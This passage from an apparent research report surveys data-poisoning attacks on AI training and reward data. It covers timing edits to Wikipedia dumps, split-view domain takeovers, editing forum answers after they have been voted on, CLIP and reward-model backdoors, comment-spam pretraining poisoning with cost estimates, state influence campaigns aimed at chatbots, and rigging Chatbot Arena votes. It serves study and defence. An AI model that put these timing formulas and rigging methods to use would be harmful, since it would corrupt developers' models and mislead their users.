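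The attacker therefore has to know when the copying will happen. In 2022, English Wikipedia produced a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. The start time alone doesn't reveal when a program will reach a particular article, but the programs worked at a similar pace every time:

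predicted copying time = start of this dump + (article's copying time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

If the program that makes Wikipedia's dumps copied an article five hours into the last dump, it will probably copy it about five hours into the next one. Wikipedia published when each dump started but not when each article was copied, which Carlini and colleagues could estimate from the edits. If the dump contains an article's 2 p.m. edit but not its 5 p.m. edit, the program copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range further, because the program copied those articles just before or after it.

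These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Predicting the next dump from the last one usually added no more than 30 minutes of error. Dumps also got slightly faster over time, so an attacker who relied on the formula alone would tend to edit too late.

To find out how long a bad edit survives, the researchers studied 18 months of past Wikipedia edits, because they considered it unethical to vandalise the site themselves. They identified reversions by words such as "revert" in editors' notes and measured the time between each reversion and the edit before it. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and 32% took more than an hour.

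An attacker who edits too late misses the dump, while one who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change. The researchers combined both risks in one estimate:

share of articles poisoned = average over all articles of (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody reverts it before the latest possible copying time)

The best of the time shifts tried for the edits would have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. This is much lower than 32% because the formula is conservative and counts an edit only if it is made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and survives until the latest.

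The estimate is optimistic in other ways. The researchers chose the best shift with hindsight, and Wikipedia would almost certainly block somebody who vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. But few attackers would want to do that. The blender company cares about only a handful of articles on soup and kitchen equipment, and it could try again at every dump, whereas the estimate is based on one attempt per article. The data also include only edits that somebody reverted. A polite sentence about a blender might stay up for months, so the company wouldn't need to time the edit.

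The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The share of articles they could have poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict.

### Wikipedia's dumps in 2026

These percentages predate a change in how Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes its dumps. In January 2026, it began publishing a new kind of export alongside the old files and cut the dumps from two a month to one (Wikimedia, 2026), so an attacker now has half as many chances per year.

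The old system still exists, though. Wikimedia's download page describes the old text dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new exports, but the foundation said in January that it had no plan to remove one of the old files, the one with the current text of all articles. If the old system still copies articles in order, the timing method from 2022 may still work on that file.

The new export instead takes its text from internal tables, according to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a planning record that also says the eventual aim is to switch off the old text export. One of these tables holds the current version of every page, and Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a daily process for updating it. An attacker would therefore need to know when the table takes in an edit, and an article's place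 in the queue might no longer matter. This could make timing harder or easier. If the table takes in all of a day's edits at a fixed hour, a single deadline might apply to every article. Neither record discusses this kind of attack, and the 6.5% estimate can't be assumed to apply to the new export.

### From datasets to rewards

Carlini and colleagues studied data for training models in general. Applying their attacks to rewards requires some inference.

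Split-view poisoning depends on whether a dataset stores its content. SHP stores the text of its Reddit comments, so later edits on Reddit can't change it. A developer who instead keeps a list of trusted pages and refetches them for each training run is vulnerable. The blender company could buy the lapsed domain of a well-regarded cooking site and rewrite its guide to soup. If the developer trains a reward model on raw text, as Fan and colleagues did, the rewritten guide would supply the preferred continuation. In a pipeline like ARES, it could influence the rubric.

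Replacing an image can have a similar effect. If a developer using Li and colleagues' caption method fetched the images again, an attacker could first replace the photograph of a red fence with one of a blue fence. The original caption would still be marked as preferred, although it would now be false.

Frontrunning matters for rewards that treat a page's text as the correct answer, such as Tencent's next-sentence rewards, which drew partly on Wikipedia. If a dump included a sentence just before an editor removed it, that sentence could become a reference answer, and the policy would earn reward for reproducing it long after its removal.

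### Old votes on new text

An attacker can do something similar on forums without any expired domains. Users of Stack Exchange and Reddit can edit an answer or comment after people have voted on it, and the votes stay. The blender company could write an excellent answer about soup that mentions no brand, wait until it has 40 votes, and then add a sentence recommending its blender. A developer who copies the page afterward gets the recommendation along with 40 votes that were cast before it was added.

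Here the text can change after its label is fixed, much as the picture behind a fixed caption can change in the image datasets. The answer still has to beat its competitors, but it can do so before the company adds advertising that would put readers off. The company can also wait to see which of its answers win and edit only those. The clean-label restriction is much weaker if the attacker can see the label before finishing the text.

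SHP's rule against edited posts doesn't appear to prevent this, because the dataset compares comments, not posts. Editing still carries some risk for the attacker. Stack Exchange moves recently edited questions up its list of active ones, where regular users may notice the new sentence and remove it. It also keeps earlier versions of each answer, so a developer could recover the text that voters saw. Reddit marks a comment as edited but doesn't show the public its earlier text.

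In 2021, Anthropic turned Wikipedia's reverted edits into preference pairs. Editors can limit frontrunning by removing bad edits quickly, but that doesn't protect these pairs, because each reversion creates a labeled pair and the page's history keeps both versions however briefly the bad one was online. The attacker doesn't have to wait for an editor, because one person with two accounts could make an edit and then revert it as vandalism.

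### When an image model supplies the reward

CLIP brings the risk closer to rewards, because developers use its score as one. It consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a vector. The score depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

score = constant × cosine of the angle between the image vector and the text vector

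*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the CLIP score to train simulated agents from short written descriptions of a task. The score was good enough for most of the tasks in the study, although some worked only with the largest public CLIP model. Developers also use the score to train image generators. *ReCAST* (2026) used it as one of its training rewards, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used it, along with other scorers, to choose the preferred image from several generated ones.

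CLIP models are trained on collections like LAION, so a poisoned collection could produce a poisoned reward. The planted error would have to affect the model's score when someone uses the model for a new purpose, and the policy would then have to learn from the affected score. Separate experiments have tested something close to each step.

*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) reproduced five existing backdoors in CLIP and tested whether they still worked when another system used the model. In one test, which resembles Best-of-N, an unpoisoned generator produced several images for a request, and the backdoored CLIP model chose the best match. The researchers measured how much more often it chose an image the attacker wanted.

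None of the five backdoors had much success in the selection test. One that works by planting examples in the training data succeeded almost every time when a classifier used the image encoder's output, but in this test it made the attacker's images 13.6 percentage points less likely to win. A backdoor planted through poisoned captions lowered their chances by 18.6 points, and the other three changed them by between −9.2 and +0.8 points. The researchers explain that a backdoor carries over only if the new system uses the part of the model that contains it.

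They then built a backdoor into the text encoder, so that adding a trigger word to a request for a car made it behave like a request for an aeroplane. This backdoor raised the attacker's success in the selection test by 75.2 points. However, the attacker has to alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and persuade others to download the altered model, which nobody can do by posting images on the web.

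These results suggest that poisoning CLIP through web data doesn't automatically poison its score. But the experiments used small models and tested only selection among existing images. Training a policy on the score repeatedly adjusts its outputs to score higher, so it might find a flaw that selection misses.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested whether a policy learns from errors in an image reward. They left the encoder unpoisoned and exploited its existing mistakes. They altered an ordinary picture of fruit so slightly that it looked the same to people, but the encoder placed it close to pictures of strawberries. They then paired the altered picture with a visibly worse one, so that annotators would choose the altered picture for its quality. In a blind test, annotators preferred the altered picture in about 92% of 120 such pairs.

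When these pairs made up 2% of the preference data, a reward model built on CLIP preferred strawberries to other fruit in every test pair, up from 55.5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew strawberries for 6% of requests for fruit before reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model, and for 90% afterwards. The attack assumes that the attacker can submit pictures for annotation and knows which encoder the developer uses. Learning the encoder is often easy, because many reward models are built on public ones.

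An encoder poisoned through its own training images might produce similar errors even if nobody alters the images in the preference data. Apparently, nobody has published an experiment that trains a policy on such an encoder's scores.

Duan and colleagues also tried to make the same model draw cats in anime style, which it never did before the attack. The poisoned reward model strongly preferred anime cats, but after reinforcement learning the policy drew them for only 2% of requests, probably because it so rarely produced one that could be rewarded. The image swaps that Carlini and colleagues tested would face the same problem, because they change how CLIP labels one exact photograph, and an image generator is very unlikely to reproduce that photograph by chance.

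## How much would an attacker have to post for enough of it to reach training?

An attacker who doesn't want to buy lapsed domains or time edits to Wikipedia can write comments on other people's pages. Most of these comments will never reach a model, because a crawler misses them or a filter removes them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many reach pretraining data. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for reward data, but the pretraining estimate is still relevant because a reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model and may keep some of what that model learned.

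### From the comment box to the training data

Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

chance of inclusion = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers first scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in these archived copies with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and converted the pages to plain text with a standard tool. The planted comment survived in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed checks for English, and 47.1% of the English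 pages passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% of the remaining pages passed every filter.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. If the blender company tried pages at random, its comment would reach the training data from roughly one page in 750. But it would presumably choose its pages, and on those that already have comments the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

The researchers simulated all of this because posting on live sites could have harmed the people using them. They posted comments only on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and its default settings accepted them without an account. Real sites are often stricter. Only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without registering, and many site owners also run spam filters, which HalfLife leaves out. The estimate also assumes that the crawler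 returns after the comment appears. With the training-data filters used here, 0.13% is therefore probably too high for an attacker who posts indiscriminately. Other developers' filters may let through more or less.

Dolma 3's filters judge a page as a whole, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. An attacker probably gains more from choosing the right page than from revising the comment.

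The blender company couldn't rely on its ordinary advertising to do the same job. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that the surrounding page can't read. The little text outside those frames came from Google or from stray code, not from advertisers.

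They left out sponsored articles and other material that a site publishes as its own text. Paid press releases, at least, seem to reach training data. In DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, the opening of a Chinese state broadcaster's press release, and the model completed it almost word for word. It also reproduced phone numbers from announcements by public relations firms.

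### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to find out whether comments that reach the training data have any effect. They mixed in text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

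The test compared two answers that were identical except for swapped names, and recorded which one the model gave a higher probability. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations, with no planted text, and tested them again. The table shows how far the planted text moved the score, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

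| Model size | 0.001% planted, after pretraining | 0.001% planted, after fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, after pretraining | 0.1% planted, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

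Before fine-tuning, even the smallest share shifted the larger models' scores by about 11 points. Fine-tuning then removed most of the shift, and more of it in large models than in small ones. At the 0.1% share, about 40% of the shift remained in the 65-million-parameter model, compared with less than 15% in the two largest. Each score averages only 60 test questions, so the remaining shifts of one or two points in the larger models may be noise.

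These results came from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily detect. Planted text without speaker labels, which looks more like a normal comment, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points at the 0.1% share. That shift disappeared completely after fine-tuning.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. Gibberish survived in only 1.2%, and a meaningless trigger word planted alongside harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore removes most crude backdoors but would leave many promotional claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

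### The figure of 250 documents

The best-known study of how many planted documents an attacker needs is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began like a normal one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

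The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

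Combining this with HalfLife gives a rough cost:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to post on 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. But most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so the attacker couldn't post on them. An attacker who tries only pages with comments needs about 6,300 posts (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

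Both figures depend on counting each comment as a full document, which favors the attacker. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 would contain only about 12,500. The two studies also planted different things, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments praising a blender would make a model praise it.

Graf and colleagues' training runs offer a better guide for the blender company. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest model. The smallest planted share they tested on that model, 0.001%, is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a 4% survival rate, the company would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the data. This would produce a shift of 11 points before fine-tuning and about 2 afterward. Fewer comments might also have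 some effect, but Graf and colleagues didn't test lower shares on that model.

The figure of 250 isn't a constant for backdoors either. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model take hidden actions with its software tools. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, it depended on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run. The number of planted examples still mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

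A backdoor may also fade with further training on clean text. In the 250-document study, the researchers planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how the planted text had been spread through training. The researchers did not test whether either pretraining backdoor survives the fine-tuning and reward training that a commercial model goes through.

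### Why the count can matter more than the share

A likely reason is that clean text rarely teaches a model anything about a made-up trigger, so if the trigger appears only in planted documents, another billion clean pages do little to counteract them. The blender company has a harder task because the web contains plenty of honest text about blenders, and adding clean data adds more of it. For a claim about a real product, the share of text on that subject that is planted may matter as well as the number of planted documents.

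The runs with rival companies give some support to the idea that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% share and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw about 270,000 planted tokens, and their scores moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points despite the tenfold difference in share. Other runs matched less closely. The 150-million-parameter model's score moved by 16.0 points with about 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model's moved by only 11.2 with 520,000. Model size varied along with the share in these runs, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

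Some attackers just want to make a model worse, and for them the share may be the better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how a model's predictions on clean text deteriorate as the poison share ε grows. They measured the relative rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. In their training runs the damage followed a power law:

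damage ≈ C × ε^a

The measured values of a were generally not whole numbers, although the researchers proved that a would be 2 if training responded smoothly to the poison. A clean model sits at the lowest point of its loss, where a small push in any direction does little harm. If poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the harm grows with ε², and halving the share of poison cuts the harm to a quarter.

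To explain this, they solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses information, and the best compromise changes with the poison share. The resulting exponent depends on a number q, which is smaller when extreme examples are more common:

- If the amount of data stays in proportion to the number of parameters, a = q / (q + 2).
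- If the data greatly outnumbers the parameters, a = 2 − 2/q.

With q = 4, these exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. Reducing the share to a tenth of its value cuts the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second, so extra clean data helps much more when data is already plentiful.

This theory is compatible with the figure of 250, because it concerns general damage rather than a hidden response to a trigger. Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor succeeded, and they used larger poison shares than the backdoor studies did. The theory also doesn't show which measure is right for a lean toward one company, which is neither a backdoor nor general damage.

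### From the pretrained model to the reward

A developer who collects clean comparisons may still start a reward model from a language model that was trained on planted text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that reward models inherit biases from the language models they start from, though no one had planted the biases it studied.

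Researchers compared ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave them to words about love and relationships. In one earlier comparison, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, yet the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love". The underlying language models, including those that had only been through pretraining, showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to those words.

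The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped. More data reduced it further, but a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models, which keep part of the original model's ability to predict text, showed a large gap after more than 630,000.

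Many preference datasets are smaller than this. The Qwen team's dataset of 15 million Stack Exchange pairs is far larger and might remove more of an inherited bias, but outsiders can also plant answers on Stack Exchange.

Apparently, nobody has planted claims in pretraining data and then measured the scores of a reward model built on the result. Christian and colleagues came closest when, to validate their method, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority. The method detected the change, but they had not put the words in web text. A natural difference between Llama and Gemma also reflects everything that went into training each model, so it may be much harder to remove than the effect of 10,000 comments.

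How much of a planted lean reaches a reward model probably depends a good deal on which model the developer starts from. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from versions of Llama and Gemma already fine-tuned to follow instructions. If fine-tuning removes most of a planted lean, as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models, a reward model that starts from a fine-tuned version would inherit only what is left, while one that starts from the pretrained model could inherit all of it. AI judges usually start from fine-tuned models too, so they may be somewhat less exposed.

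Planted pretraining text might also help a poisoned reward work. A poisoned reward can fail when the policy hardly ever produces the rewarded behaviour, and planted text might already have made the policy a little more likely to name the blender. No published experiment seems to have tested planted text and a poisoned reward together.

### Influence campaigns aimed at chatbots

Some governments and their contractors already publish on the scale these estimates require. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for spreading disinformation. The files include plans for imitation Wikipedias, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. According to one of the agency's planning papers, a project aimed at Germany had created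 200,000 web pages and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month. The page count is the agency's own figure, and the paper doesn't name the sites.

Israel does this too. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israeli-funded website that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to pick up. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) reports that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing American opinion, and that part of its influence spending goes toward material of this kind.

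The best-studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to training data, but the NewsGuard statement quoted in the article refers to data that chatbots retrieve.

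The difference matters because a developer can block a site from live search, but if the model learned the claim in training, the developer has to train it out or start again with cleaner data.

Later tests of live search produced very different numbers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers blamed these cases on gaps in reliable coverage, which leave a chatbot with little else to cite, rather than on deliberate manipulation of the models.

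By contrast, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The two results are compatible because this study deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both suggest that a campaign does best where nobody else has written much. The blender company would struggle to influence answers about the "best blender" but might do well with a question that no independent reviewer has answered.

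There is less evidence about training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later count is around 0.002% of the 2 billion or so items in a single monthly crawl, but far more than 250. If a developer's filters kept only one in 20, about 2,000 would remain. But these are news articles on many subjects, not copies of one planted message. DFRLab couldn't test their effect because Llama 3.1 405B's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles were published.

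DFRLab tested a Meta model on older propaganda. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concluded that being in the archive doesn't guarantee a place in the training data. That is true, but the failed test doesn't prove that Meta left the pages out, because a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it. Reproducing the RT article also doesn't show that the model would present its claims as true.

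Propaganda can also reach training through more respectable sites. *"Pravda" Network*, an investigation by the Finnish company CheckFirst, found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language versions of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sentence that a link supports may repeat the article's claim, although the link alone doesn't carry the article's text into a dataset.

The strongest evidence of an effect through training concerns Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking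 those sites would miss most of the matching documents.

The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on scripted articles, followed by ordinary fine-tuning in English. After just 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Unlike the lean in Graf and colleagues' larger models, this one clearly survived fine-tuning. However, Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese, and the articles were given to it together at the end of pretraining, while an outsider's posts would be scattered among billions of other pages.

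Commercial models were evidently trained on such material too. When Waight and colleagues gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Messing, a co-author, later found considerably higher rates in newer models. The Chinese government probably wrote most of these articles for human readers, and the researchers think any influence on models has so far been unintentional.

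Languages with less text online are more exposed, because the same number of articles makes up a larger share of that text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media account for as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

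## Can votes be manipulated so that planted answers count as preferred?

When a reward model is trained on forum votes, a planted answer helps the attacker only if it gets more votes than the answer it is paired with. If it gets fewer, the model learns to score the answer without the planted claim higher. The number of votes an attacker needs depends partly on how the developer chooses which answers to pair.

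### A thread with five answers

For *WorldPM*, the Qwen team took two answers at random from each thread, as long as their net votes differed. Suppose someone asks how to make smooth soup and gets five answers, all with different vote totals, and one of them comes from the blender company. Five answers make ten possible pairs. The company's answer is in four of them, so the developer draws it 40% of the time. Its rank decides what happens next:

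| Rank of the planted answer | Drawn and preferred | Drawn and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 10% |
| Third | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 10% | 30% |
| Fifth | 0% | 40% |

An answer in third place out of five gains the company nothing on average, and a less popular one does harm. Suppose the answers have 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 votes, and the company's has 3. Three more votes would put it first, doubling its chance of being preferred and removing the risk of rejection. A one-vote lead is enough unless the developer sets a minimum margin. Requiring a lead of more than ten votes would make rigging a label much harder, but it would also discard much of the data, because most replies don't get that many upvotes.

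A planted answer is more likely to be drawn in a short thread, since the chance of drawing any particular one of n answers is 2/n. Many threads have very few answers. In the 2017 data that *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) used, Stack Exchange's English site had 2.4 answers per question, Super User had 1.5 and Mathematics had 1.4. A question with only one answer produces no pair, so an attacker who adds a second answer creates one, and the developer is certain to draw it if the votes differ. If the existing answer has no votes, a single upvote is enough to make the planted answer count as preferred.

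### What one early vote does

People usually see an answer's score before they vote, so a fake vote may attract real ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly altered the ratings of comments (101,281 in all, according to MIT News). A comment that received a positive rating from the researchers was 32% more likely than an untreated one to get another from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Negative ratings had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. The positive effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

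Glenski and Weninger found a different pattern on Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). Every two minutes for several months, their software picked a new post and a new comment and gave each an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later, they recorded the final scores, leaving out their own votes. An upvote raised the average score of posts by 11%, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. An upvote did not significantly change the average score of comments, but a downvote lowered it by 37%.

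The difference may come from how the sites display comments. Reddit puts low-scoring comments further down and initially shows only the top 200 in a thread, so a downvoted comment may disappear from view before anyone can correct its score. SHP compares comments, so an attacker on Reddit might gain more by downvoting rivals than by upvoting a planted comment. The attacker would have to vote early, because votes on comments had much less influence after about half an hour. But most comments in the experiment never received any votes, and a single fake vote can decide the label between two such comments without influencing other voters.

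The author's profile also affects votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* tried to separate the effect of a Stack Exchange user's reputation from the quality of their answers. People who answer popular questions gain reputation faster, so the researchers used the popularity of the questions a user had previously answered to estimate the effect of reputation alone. They found that a higher reputation score brought few extra votes, but gold badges, the site's rarest awards, brought considerably more. The estimate is valid only if answering popular questions doesn't also improve a user's later answers, which the data can't confirm. If the estimate is right, a planted answer from an account with gold badges has an advantage even without bought votes.

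### Buying votes and getting caught

The market for fake popularity is easiest to study on GitHub, a software-sharing site where users give projects stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes merchants who usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star one another's projects, and companies that offer gifts for stars.

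The researchers built a detector that looks for accounts that star a single project and then go quiet, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. For example, it could flag three accounts and three projects if each project received stars from at least two of the accounts within 30 days. Merchants find this second pattern hard to avoid because they have to deliver on time with a limited supply of accounts.

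The detector found 6.0 million suspected fake stars from between July 2019 and December 2024, about 2% of the stars in the archive the researchers searched, and 18,617 projects with fake star campaigns. When the researchers tested it on a known malware campaign, it caught 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. Up to 90% of the projects and accounts it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, about 16 times the usual rate. Fake stars attracted real attention to projects for less than two months, after which they were a liability.

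An attacker who targets a reward needs a fake vote to last only until the developer copies the forum. Two or three fake votes could decide a forum thread, whereas He and colleagues ignored any project with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars to avoid false alarms. An attacker who used the same accounts in hundreds of threads might still create the group pattern. But Stack Exchange and Reddit show developers only vote totals, not who voted for what, so only the forums themselves can look for that pattern.

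In an experiment in 2013 and 2014, Glenski and Weninger used software to cast roughly 129,000 votes on Reddit, and regularly checked that Reddit had not blocked it or ignored its votes. They believed the votes counted because the software didn't favour any subject, community or author, whereas vote spam typically does. A company promoting one product would have to favour its own answers, and Reddit has had more than a decade to improve its detection, so this result is a poor guide to what would work today.

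### Rigging chatbot rankings

Researchers have studied vote rigging in more detail on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. It also releases some of the votes as public preference data, so a rigged vote could become a training label.

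To help a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise its responses. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues did this with a simple classifier based on word counts, which was over 95% accurate with well-chosen prompts. In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, they needed 3,127 rigged votes to raise the fifth-ranked model to first place. This took 206,000 prompts, because the site picks models at random and the attacker had to wait for the target to appear.

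Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, voted on every pair instead of waiting for the target model to appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a defeat for a model just above the target can help the target even when the target isn't in the comparison. With 20,000 rigged votes, this moved models up about 10 places, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target.

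When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which ranks first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed which model ranked first in a released set of 57,477 votes by reversing 3 of them or adding 9. These were the most influential votes they could find, and the same number of random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Putting the new model ahead by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes, on average across their datasets.

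Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, in a released set of about 100,000 votes, many models could rise two or three places if an attacker controlled fewer than 2,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The site's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so an attacker might need around 50 times as many votes for a similar rise there.

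Fleisig and colleagues also moved models up by as many as 15 places without rigging any votes, by adding copies of other models that the target usually beat. Adding weak answers to a forum thread could have a similar effect. If the blender company's answer is losing to the only other answer, a developer who draws that pair will always mark it as rejected. With three even less popular answers in the thread, it would rank second of five, preferred in 30% of draws and rejected in 10%. This follows from the sampling rule, but apparently nobody has tested it on forum data.

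All four teams worked with copies of past votes and did not alter the live rankings. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues in early 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. Raising a model's rank also does not by itself change a reward. A reward model trained on the rigged votes might learn to favour the winning model's style, but these studies did not test that.

### Raising the price of a vote

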